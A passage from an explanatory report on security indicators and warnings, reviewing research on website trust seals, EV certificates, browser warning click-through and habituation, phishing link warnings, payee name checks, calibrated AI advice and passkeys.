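Between 115 and 153 people saw each design, so the surveys could have missed small improvements. Participants also saw pictures and were not risking their own passwords, although the researchers argue that real users would be even less attentive.

### Seals that attracted less trustworthy sites

Private organisations also tried to certify honest sites by selling seals that websites could display on their own pages. The best known came from TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared about half a million popular websites with and without such seals. He measured trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to sites with new email addresses to count the spam, and installed the sites' programs on test machines to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat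 on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. A shopper who avoided every site with a TRUSTe seal would have met bad sites slightly less often than one who ignored the seals.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to work out when a seal should make a sensible person more confident. It should do so only if honest sites carry it more often than dishonest ones:

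P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In his data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A user who saw the seal should therefore have lowered their estimate of the odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half.

The explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager for a deal are those the other side least wants. An untrustworthy site has a strong reason to buy a seal because it needs to reassure people. A careful check would turn it away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and earned its fees from the sites it certified. Edelman reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. The share of its members that counted as untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the early members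 by their later behaviour.

Edelman suggests that people can keep trusting worthless seals because many users learn slowly or never learn, so respectable early members such as Microsoft lent credibility to those who joined later. A "verified" label on an AI agent's tools could lose its value in the same way if its issuer checked little and earned money from every approval.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate, every certified site had to make changes first, and SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said one of the four bad sites Edelman named was never a member and appeared on its list by mistake. Some of this is fair, since a site could keep its privacy promises and still send hundreds of emails a week. But SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to sites with and without seals, so its strictness alone can't explain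 the gap. The gap also remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

BBBOnLine, a stricter scheme, may have done better. It required applicants to join a local business bureau with its own rules, and only 3 of 287 sites with its seal were untrustworthy. Those numbers are too small to show that sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without one, and the scheme later closed to new applicants.

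### The defence of EV, and its removal

EV certificates did not have TRUSTe's problem, and their sellers made this their main defence. *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast from Sectigo (formerly Comodo CA), cited university research that found EV sites were much less likely to be involved in phishing or malware. *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse* (Saltaformaggio and Konte, 2019), which Sectigo hosts, also cites earlier work that found no association between EV domains and phishing sites.

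*Intent to Ship* (Thayer, 2019) announced Mozilla's plan to move the name out of Firefox's address bar, and the two sides then argued about this evidence. Doug Beattie, who worked for the certification authority GlobalSign, said that criminals avoided EV because the checks left a trail back to them. He called the Stripe and "Identity Verified" demonstrations contrived, and said that customers would not pay extra for something without value. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla replied that criminals had no reason to buy an EV certificate when a cheap one worked just as well. He added that attackers might find an EV certificate worth getting if users trusted EV sites more. Jonathan Rudenberg pointed out that criminals constantly imitated banks, even though most banks had EV certificates.

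Both sides could be right about the facts. Sites with an EV certificate were less likely to be fraudulent, unlike sites with TRUSTe's seal. But a person on a fake bank page needed to notice that the company name was missing, and the low fraud rate among EV sites didn't help them do that. The low rate may also have depended on users ignoring the name, as Rescorla suggested. The $177 that Ian Carroll spent would not have deterred a criminal who expected to empty bank accounts.

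Apple removed company names from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome 77 followed in 2019, and Firefox 70 in October of that year. Both moved the name to the panel behind the padlock. When Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, explained the change, it conceded that no single study had proved the display useless or beyond repair. It based the decision on the research as a whole, the space the name took up, and the confusion some names caused.

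Entrust Datacard, which sells certificates, proposed as a compromise that browsers show the padlock and address in green only for EV sites, with the full identity one click away. But Jackson's untrained participants had ignored an entirely green address bar, and Thompson's surveys did not require anyone to notice that the green was missing. Thompson and colleagues recommended that browsers detect suspicious addresses, such as one that closely resembles a popular site's, and interrupt the user with a warning.

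## When do security warnings work, and when do people stop reading them?

Unlike the padlock and the company name, an active warning doesn't depend on people noticing that something is missing, but early laboratory studies still found that many people clicked past it. Researchers later counted responses on people's own computers and found that most people turned back from sites the browser flagged as malicious, but most Chrome users ignored certificate warnings.

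### What people did in the laboratory

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) describes the phishing study that Cranor later used as her worked example. The researchers told 60 participants that the study was about online shopping. Participants bought paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item on eBay with their own credit cards. After each purchase, the experimenter sent them an email that imitated the shop's and threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link to a fake login page.

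People in the Firefox group saw a dimmed copy of the page with an active warning on top. Internet Explorer users saw either a full-page active warning or a small pop-up that made no recommendation, which the researchers counted as passive. A control group saw no warning.

| Warning | People in group | Entered their details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, active | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, active | 20 | 9 |
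| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning worked no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and a keystroke closed it if the person had already started typing. But by the researchers' count, 79% of the people who saw an active warning heeded it, so this study is poor evidence that people simply ignore warnings.

The Internet Explorer warning probably did worse than Firefox's because it looked familiar. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, and people who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it (r = 0.51). Internet Explorer used a similar page for a less serious problem, and one participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those". However, the researchers assigned people to groups by the browser they already used, so the two groups may have differed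 in other ways.

That less serious problem was a certificate error. A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm that it has reached the right site over a secure connection. An attacker may be intercepting the traffic, or the site owner may just have forgotten to renew a certificate.

Certificate warnings did much worse in the laboratory. *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) showed them to 100 people who were looking up information online. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports that with Internet Explorer 7, 90% of participants continued to their bank's site and all of them continued to a university library's. With Firefox 3, which had a more complicated warning, 55% continued to the bank's site and 60% to the library's. Yet in an online survey by Sunshine and colleagues, fewer than half of 409 people said they would continue.

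Another group repeated the experiment, and most people again continued to the bank. More than 40% of these participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

### Twenty-five million warnings on people's own computers

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by using reports that Firefox and Chrome collect from users who agree to share data. They counted 25,405,944 warnings, mostly in May and June 2013, and recorded whether people turned back or continued.

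| Reason for the warning | Ignored in Firefox | Ignored in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software on the site | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Five of the six warnings stopped most people who saw them. The Firefox certificate figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 10,976 warnings, all in pre-release versions of the browser. People ignored warnings less often than in the earlier laboratory studies. The researchers suggest this is because browser makers had since redesigned their warnings, partly in response to those studies, and because people at home had no experimenter's task to finish.

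The rows of the table measure different things. Both browsers based their malware and phishing warnings on a Google list with very few mistakes, so people who ignored these warnings were nearly always wrong. The share who turned back, which ranged from 77% to 93%, is therefore close to the share of real threats that the warnings stopped. Certificate warnings are often false alarms. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a certificate warning. Some of the people behind the 70.2% click-through rate were right to continue, but nobody knows how many, because the browsers could not tell which warnings came from attacks.

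Technical skill did not seem to help. Linux users, whom the researchers considered more skilled, ignored 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing.

### Why Chrome's certificate warning did worse

Part of the 37-point gap between the browsers came from differences in which warnings were counted. Firefox saved a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's hypothetical example, someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would ignore 50% of warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also didn't let users bypass certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures left out warnings that people might have been especially likely to heed. The researchers estimate that this exclusion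 could explain up to 15 of the 37 points.

Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of design by showing randomly chosen Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). Users ignored 56.1% of these warnings, compared with 67.9% of Chrome's own. The copy left out Firefox's final confirmation box. After allowing for that, the researchers attributed between 12 and 20 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers to design.

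The experiment covered 130,754 warnings and tested several smaller changes. Earlier research had found that people behave more cooperatively near pictures of watching eyes, so the team added a picture of a policeman to one version of Chrome's warning and a criminal to another. Neither changed the click-through rate by more than 1.4 points. Requiring an extra click deterred few people, since 98% of those who made the first click also made the second. That left the wording, layout and choice of default button as possible reasons for Firefox's advantage.

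### Safer behaviour without better understanding

Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, and first tried to make people understand it. They wanted users to know three things:

1. The danger comes from an attacker on the network, not from the website.
2. The attacker could see the user's data on that site, but not the files on their computer.
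3. A warning about a bank is more likely to be real than one about a carelessly run site, because banks seldom misconfigure their certificates.

The old text explained that the operating system did not trust the issuer of the certificate. The new text had the heading "Your connection is not private" and one sentence about attackers stealing information such as passwords. A readability formula put the old text at an eleventh-grade level and the new one between sixth and seventh grade. The researchers used 7,537 responses to one-question surveys to compare the new wording with the wording of four existing browser warnings.

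Participants chose between two answers about what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Participants also chose what a hacker might see if someone ignored a warning on a bank's site. Only 18% of those who saw the new text chose bank statements alone, while 65% chose every item on the list, including documents on their own computer.

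The third result was more encouraging. People rated an attack as more likely when paying bills than when watching films, whichever text they saw. Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that people have some ability to spot false alarms. But respondents may just have thought that hackers are more interested in bank accounts than in films.

The team failed to get users to understand the warning, which had been its main goal, so it tried instead to get more of them to follow the warning's advice. It made the button for leaving the site bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind a plain button marked "Advanced". The researchers call this opinionated design, which means using the appearance of the choices to promote the recommended one. In the summer of 2014 they randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to one of four warnings.

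| Text | Visual design | Turned back | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The new text alone raised adherence by 1.2 points, which could be chance, and the new design added another 26 points. Google released the grey version to everyone in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the improvement was not just due to novelty.

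People acted more safely even though most still couldn't say what the danger was. But the researchers couldn't see which warnings came from real attacks, so they didn't know whether people had become better at telling attacks from harmless errors. Suppose that one certificate warning in 100 is real and that people respond to real and false warnings alike. In every 10,000 warnings, a rise in compliance from 37% to 62% would stop 25 more attacks and turn people away from 2,475 more legitimate connections.

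It could still be worthwhile if an attack does more than 99 times as much harm as a needless retreat. Phishing and malware warnings, by contrast, are nearly always right, so people who follow them without understanding them will nearly always be safer. Following a warning without understanding it is therefore enough when the software can identify the safer choice and a needless refusal does little harm. But an agent that asks permission to delete files often can't determine whether the user should agree. If its designers made the "deny" button bright blue, people would probably refuse both dangerous and safe actions more often.

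Even when a site is almost certainly dangerous, a browser may do better to persuade people to stay away than to block them. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, explain that Chrome let people past its malware warnings because they might otherwise turn off the protection or open the site in another browser. Hiding the link to continue carries a similar risk, and someone who can't find it and switches browsers counts as having heeded the warning. Felt's team found no complaints in Chrome's help centre about a missing link, but people who have already switched have little reason to complain.

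### How repetition wears a warning out

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans to measure habituation to warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and fell further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed the decline over a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a scanner for half an hour a day and looked at pictures of software, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between appearances by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or growing larger.

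An eye tracker counted the points where people's eyes paused on each image, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Both the eye movements and the brain scans showed a slower decline for warnings that changed.

People may look less at a warning because they recognise it and have already decided to obey it, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment that measured what people did. They built an app store for Android phones and told students that somebody else ran it. For three weeks, the students installed and ranked three apps every weekday. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app wanted. The researchers had told students to reject any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and the students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started.

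The 102 students in the analysis saw about five permission warnings a day. For 55 of them the warning always looked the same, and for the other 47 its appearance kept changing. At first, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students who saw the unchanging warning rejected 55%, while those who saw the changing one rejected 76%.

Varying the appearance therefore prevented about two thirds of the decline. The researchers analysed only the risky apps, so they measured how often students rejected risky apps but not how often they rejected safe ones. The changing warnings may have made students read the list more carefully or made them warier of every app. These warnings drew attention to the warning as a whole, unlike designs that point people to the one fact that should determine their decision.

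Another explanation for the decline is that the students learned that the risky apps did no harm. Vance and colleagues reply that the apps were equally harmless for both groups, which is a good argument that habituation caused much of the difference between them. But it doesn't explain why the second group's rate also fell, from 87% to 76%. Those students may have become habituated more slowly, or may have reasonably concluded that the danger wasn't real.

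### Warnings that people have never seen before

Felt and colleagues reported that most Chrome users in 2014 saw at most one certificate warning a month, which seems too few for much habituation. Yet people made half of their decisions about these warnings within about two seconds, possibly because they had learned to dismiss similar-looking messages, as Internet Explorer's users seem to have done in 2008.

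In an online test, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019, *The Fog of Warnings*) found that people who had repeatedly seen an ordinary notification paid less attention to a security warning that appeared once, and were less likely to heed it. They also found that the effect depended on how similar the two looked, and that it did not come from tiredness.

A later paper with the same main title, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), adds two field experiments and one with brain scans. According to the paper, habituation can spread in this way even when people consciously know the difference between a notification and a warning. Designers can reduce the effect by making warnings look different or by requiring a different action to dismiss them. But if every app used red, jiggling messages for routine news, people would probably learn to dismiss those too. An agent that asks for approval many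 times a day might make its users pay less attention to other warnings as well as to its own.

Timing matters too. BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* describes a study that interrupted people with security messages at different moments. Among people about to close a web page, 74% ignored the message, as did 79% of those watching a video and 87% of those copying a confirmation code. They may have ignored it just because they were busy. The researchers found that waiting for a free moment helped substantially. Software update messages can wait for such a moment, but a browser has to block a dangerous page immediately.

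### Ignoring a warning for a reason

A person habituated to a warning hardly reads it. Someone else may read it, remember that such warnings are usually wrong, and decide to continue. Both people click the same button, so a click-through rate doesn't distinguish them. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes consciously decide to ignore warnings, and cite Herley's *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), which argues that it can be rational for users to reject security advice.

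In the invented example of certificate warnings, where 99 in 100 are false and a person can't tell which one is real, obeying all of them means giving up 99 harmless visits to avoid one attack. A person might sensibly continue every time on a recipe site with no password to steal, but would be foolish to do so on their bank's site.

Akhawe and Felt's data could reflect either fatigue or experience. Chrome users ignored 81.8% of warnings about certificates from an untrusted issuer, the most common error, but only 57.4% of those about expired certificates. About half of the people who continued past an untrusted issuer did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. The researchers see this as a sign of fatigue. But a site with an untrusted issuer shows the error on every visit, so regular visitors may have learned that it is harmless there, while a newly expired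 certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work.

Some people who continued past a warning were still thinking about what they were doing. Before continuing past a certificate error, Firefox users saw a ticked box that would make the browser accept the certificate permanently. They unticked it in 21.3% of cases, which suggests that they remained wary of the site.

The best evidence that people have reasons for ignoring warnings comes from Almuhimedi and colleagues' analysis of 3,875,758 malware warnings in early 2014. Chrome users ignored 25.4% of the warnings about sites they had visited before, but only 13.1% of those about sites they hadn't visited. The warning looked the same in both cases, so habituation to its appearance can't easily explain the difference. In a separate survey of 1,397 people about hypothetical warnings, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely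 to contain malware and that the warning was probably a mistake.

A site's good reputation is a bad reason to ignore a warning, because attackers can break into reputable sites or place harmful advertisements on them. The programming site php.net and several other well-known sites appeared on Google's list in October 2013, around the time the share of ignored warnings rose as high as 27%. People could also change their minds when they had better information. In February 2013, an attack on an advertising network caused warnings on YouTube and ABC News. Some news outlets advised people to heed them, and the share of ignored warnings fell from 15% to 8%. It returned to 15% after the warnings disappeared from those sites. One episode can't prove that the news reports caused the drop, but people who had stopped reading warnings would probably not have responded this way.

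The two causes need different remedies. If people have stopped reading accurate warnings, designers can vary how the warnings look and show fewer unimportant messages. If the warnings are usually wrong, making them harder to ignore mostly turns people away from harmless sites, and may also annoy them. Indiana University's *Fear as a Complex Emotion* (2025) summarises a study of phone security notifications in which people who felt more irritation than fear were more likely to reject the recommendation.

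Browser makers can instead remove the causes of false alarms. Felt's slides, also titled *Improving SSL warnings*, list several that don't involve attackers, including a wrong clock on the user's computer, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi networks. In the invented example, removing nine out of ten false alarms would leave about ten for every real attack. Obeying every warning would then be worthwhile if an attack did more than about 10 times as much harm as a needless retreat, down from 99 times, even if users understood the warnings no better.

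## Which signals have helped people tell safe from unsafe?

Chrome's redesigned certificate warning made more people turn back, but Google couldn't tell whether they had become better at spotting attacks. Researchers have tested other designs on both safe and dangerous cases, and some helped people tell the two apart. The most successful designs drew people's attention to the fact that determined whether a case was safe, and taught them how to judge it.

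### Making people read the line that matters

A dialog that asks whether to install a program often contains only one useful clue, the publisher's name. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested ways of getting people to read it. They paid online workers a dollar to review three games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's site, which said it needed Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in and displayed what looked like a Windows installation dialog. Some people saw "Microsoft Corporation" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two o's.

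The 2,277 people who reached the dialog each saw one of twelve versions. One printed the publisher's name in yellow on black. Others disabled the install option until people did something, such as retyping the name or dragging the mouse across it, but people could always cancel immediately. The last column of this table shows d′, calculated here from the researchers' counts.

| Dialog | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher | d′ |
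|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39% | 37% | 0.06 |
| Name in yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Name highlighted, then swiped with the mouse | 68% | 33% | 0.93 |
| Name retyped | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |

People who saw the standard dialog were barely more likely to refuse the fake publisher than the real one. Retyping and swiping helped people tell the two apart, because they raised refusals of the fake software by almost 30 percentage points but hardly changed refusals of the real software. A small pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name helped much less, and 55% of those who saw it installed the fake program.

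Reading the misspelled name did not always stop people from installing the fake program. Of the 96 people who retyped the name, 31 still installed the program, and 23 of those 31 later picked the misspelled name from a list. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

The same designs did less well in a second experiment, in which a game asked for access either to a website cookie (harmless) or to every file on the computer (dangerous). A ten-second delay raised refusals of the dangerous request from 49% to 81%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless one from 43% to 76%. People were no better at telling the two apart (d′ was 0.16 with the delay and 0.17 without it), so the delay only made them more cautious. With retyping, 93% refused the dangerous request and 77% refused the harmless one. Only about 30 to 40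 people saw each version of each new design, so the experiment could have missed moderate improvements. Judging what a game needs may also be harder than noticing a misspelled company name.

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues then tested whether their designs would still work after people had seen them many times. They asked 872 people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. The highlighted line contained only a running count for the first half of that time, then changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with the standard dialog followed it, compared with nearly three quarters of those who had to retype the line. The yellow-on-black text, which had done well when it was new, did no better than the standard dialog.

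Everyone in that experiment had seen many dialogs before the change, so it could not measure how much repetition had reduced their attention. In *Harder to Ignore* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it with groups that had seen only a few. When the dialog had no special design, people who had seen more repetitions were a third as likely to respond to the change. Some of the designs that delayed people also lost their effect with repetition, but the two that made people interact with the line itself did not. These tests had no dangerous option to refuse, so they measured attention but not whether people could tell safe from unsafe.

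These designs slow people down. Swiping took a median of 37 seconds the first time, mostly because people had to learn how to do it, and under five seconds after practice. Retyping was the slowest design in both security experiments. The researchers expected it to be quite annoying and suggested keeping it for decisions where a mistake would be especially serious.

### Warnings on the suspicious link

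The useful clue in an email is usually the address behind a link, which the visible text can disguise. Email programs often put a phishing warning in a banner at the top of the message, so the reader has to work out which link is suspicious. Petelka, Zou and Schaub (*Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, 2019) put the warning beside the link and showed the link's real address in the warning. In some versions they also disabled the original link, so people had to click the address in the warning to continue.

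In one study, 701 people were asked to check whether the links in ten emails worked, without being told that three of the emails contained phishing links. People who saw no warning clicked 77% of the phishing links. The share was 44% with a banner, 34% with a warning always visible beside the link, and 9% when the warning appeared as the mouse reached the link and the original link was disabled. People with the banner hovered over phishing links for longer than people with link warnings did, which suggests that they were looking for the problem, but many of them still clicked.

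People clicked safe links about equally often in every group, so the warnings didn't make them wary of links in general. But the software had flagged all three phishing links and no safe ones, so people only had to follow the warnings. Real detectors make mistakes. Petelka and colleagues cite one with a false positive rate of 1.35% at best, and an estimate that one email in 2,000 is phishing. At those rates, even a detector that caught every phishing email would raise about 27 false warnings for every correct one.

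In a later experiment, reported in *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues gave 1,320 people 15 emails each. Three contained phishing links with a warning, and one safe email carried the same warning by mistake. People clicked 38.5% of the phishing links when they could continue only through the address in the warning, and 49.2% when the original link also worked. But they clicked only 32.8% of the wrongly flagged safe links, so they refused these at least as often as the dangerous ones.

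This comparison is slightly biased against the warning, because the false alarm always came after the other three warnings, and people clicked less as they saw more warnings. Clicking a phishing link also led to the genuine company's site, and 131 people said this made them trust the warnings less or click through later ones. Even so, showing people the real address did not clearly help them recognise a false alarm. One participant wrote that a fake Western Union address seemed suspicious, "but for all I know, that's their actual website."

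### Teaching people what the signal means

Combining a link warning with instruction produced the clearest improvement in people's ability to tell safe from unsafe. In *Better Together*, Berens, Schaub and colleagues (2024) tested a browser add-on called TORPEDO, which shows a box when the user moves the mouse over a link. The box displays the real address and highlights the part that identifies the site's owner. Its frame is green if the site is among the most visited in the country. Otherwise the frame is grey and the link stays disabled for three seconds. A warning triangle appears if the software finds a known trick, such as link text that names a different site.

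The researchers asked 409 people in Germany to judge 16 emails, half of them phishing. Some people first read a short tutorial about the frames, and some watched a five-minute video about reading web addresses.

| What people had | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails called phishing | Mean d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address in the status bar | 54% | 18% | 1.01 |
| Address beside the link | 57% | 16% | 1.13 |
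| Address beside the link, and the video | 91% | 18% | 2.12 |
| TORPEDO without its tutorial | 63% | 14% | 1.42 |
| TORPEDO with its tutorial | 86% | 2% | 2.51 |
| TORPEDO with its tutorial, and the video | 97% | 3% | 2.92 |

The highest possible d′, a measure of how well people told phishing from legitimate emails, was 3.38 in this test. TORPEDO without its tutorial was not significantly better than an ordinary display of the address. With the tutorial, people caught more phishing and rejected fewer legitimate emails, which extra caution alone could not explain. They also correctly accepted 99% of the legitimate emails with a plain grey frame and 97% of those with a warning triangle, so they weren't just trusting green frames.

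The video and the add-on helped with different things. People who had the add-on and tutorial caught only 54% of addresses with a slightly altered company name, such as "arnazon" for "amazon". The video told viewers to check addresses letter by letter, and people who had both the video and the add-on caught 92% of these fakes.

These numbers probably overstate how well people would detect phishing in an ordinary inbox. Participants knew they were looking for phishing and had learned how to spot it only minutes before. The researchers also excluded ten people as statistical outliers, all from the two groups with the highest scores. Those people probably had low scores, since their groups' averages were near the maximum. But excluding six people from a group that ended with 39 can't explain a d′ nearly three times as high as with the status bar.

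Training built into a warning may also help people after the warning is gone. *Embedding training within warnings improves skills of identifying* (2019) describes an experiment in which warnings with training protected people no better than Chrome's phishing warning while the warnings were present, but protected them better in the two later phases.

### Checking the name on a bank transfer

A bank transfer goes to an account number, and for years British banks did not check whether the account belonged to the person named on the payment. A mistyped digit could send the money to a stranger, and a criminal could send a customer a builder's invoice with a different account number on it. Name checks compare the two before the money leaves. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes how the European version works:

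1. The customer enters a name and an account number.
2. The customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether they belong together.
3. The recipient's bank answers that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that it can't check. If they nearly match, the customer sees the real account holder's name.

The customer then decides whether to pay. The software makes the comparison and reports a mismatch, so people don't have to remember what they should see, as they would with the company name in a browser's address bar.

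Britain's version is called Confirmation of Payee. The Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it, and they had mostly done so by July 2020. The regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reported that misdirected payments then fell as a share of all payments, in both number and value. The Scottish Government's *ScotPayments Confirmation of Payee driving efficiency and fraud prevention* (2025) reported that returned payments at one public body using the service fell to zero between August and December 2024, compared with the same months of 2023. This result comes from a single customer, but it is consistent with the national trend.

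The effect on fraud is less clear. Scams that name checks can prevent rose at the six banking groups in the first year. The regulator thought they would have risen more without the checks, because fraud grew generally during the pandemic. Its best evidence was that fewer of these scams sent money to banks with name checks, while more sent it to banks without them. This suggests that the checks hindered criminals, but also that some moved their accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) still cited only "some evidence" that the checks had slowed the growth of some scams.

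Criminals also found ways around the check. Some persuaded victims to ignore a mismatch by saying the bank had just opened a "safe" account for them and the system couldn't recognise it yet. Others used accounts whose names did match. Like a padlock or an EV certificate, a matching name doesn't show that the owner is honest.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports that British banks were running over two million name checks a day. It is hard to tell how much the checks contributed to more recent falls in fraud, because banks have also had to reimburse many scam victims since October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* found that losses fell by about 21% after the reimbursement rule took effect, but the study evaluated that rule and the publication of banks' fraud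 figures, not the name checks.

Australia introduced name checks in July 2025. A year later, Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) reported that customers of one institution had abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match" result. Over 10,000 of these, less than 2%, were going to accounts on a list kept by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange. The rest could have been typing errors, unlisted frauds or correct payments under an unfamiliar name, and the operator doesn't say how many of each. Customers also spent about three times as long on a "no match" result as on a match, so they were at least paying attention to it.

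None of these reports counts both the correct payments people cancelled because of a mismatch and the fraudulent payments they made despite one. The good evidence is therefore about mistakes, where the payer wants to know about a mismatch and no criminal is there to explain it away.

### When the advice comes from an AI system

People who ask an AI system for advice can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to prevent people from accepting wrong answers by using cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI system. In one version people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in a third they saw it only if they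 asked.

People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw each suggestion immediately, along with an explanation. But they rated the most helpful designs worst, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Following fewer wrong suggestions also doesn't by itself show that people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

An AI can also say when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was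 not statistically significant.

Edelman's rule for website seals also applies to an AI's expressions of doubt, which are informative only if the AI doubts a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and expresses doubt about 30 of them. If 15 of those 30 are wrong, a user who rejects every doubtful answer avoids 15 of the 20 errors and loses 15 right answers. If the AI picks the 30 at random, the same user avoids only about 6 errors and loses about 24 right answers.

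Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, tested explanations worded to reflect the models' internal confidence. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. With the reworded explanations, people's estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This wording helps only to the extent that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it can't reveal an error that the model makes confidently.

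In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that an AI's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A contradiction is at least some evidence that an answer is wrong, while an AI can give a fluent explanation for any answer.

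Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked at both kinds of mistake. Their 400 participants answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures, then saw an AI's advice and answered again. The researchers compared three ways of discouraging blind trust, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain passages. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people also rejected advice that was right, so they generally didn't get better at choosing when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing wrongly.

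### Leaving the check to the computer

Every design discussed so far leaves the final decision to a person. Password managers and passkeys spare users from having to judge whether a login page belongs to the site it claims to be.

A password manager stores each password with the domain where the user created it, and offers to fill it in only on that domain. It compares domains letter by letter, so it would offer nothing on bankofthevvest.com, the lookalike address from Jackson's experiment, however convincing the page looked. But the user can still copy the password into the fake page, and may do so if they think the software has failed. The lack of an offer is then only a missing signal, like a missing padlock, although it is harder to overlook because the user has to do extra work.

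A passkey closes this gap by replacing the password with a pair of cryptographic keys:

1. When the user creates a passkey, their device generates the two keys. It sends the public key to the site and keeps the private key, recording which domain it belongs to.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number called a challenge.
3. The browser checks the domain of the page and lets it use only a passkey that belongs to that domain.
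4. The user approves with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key.

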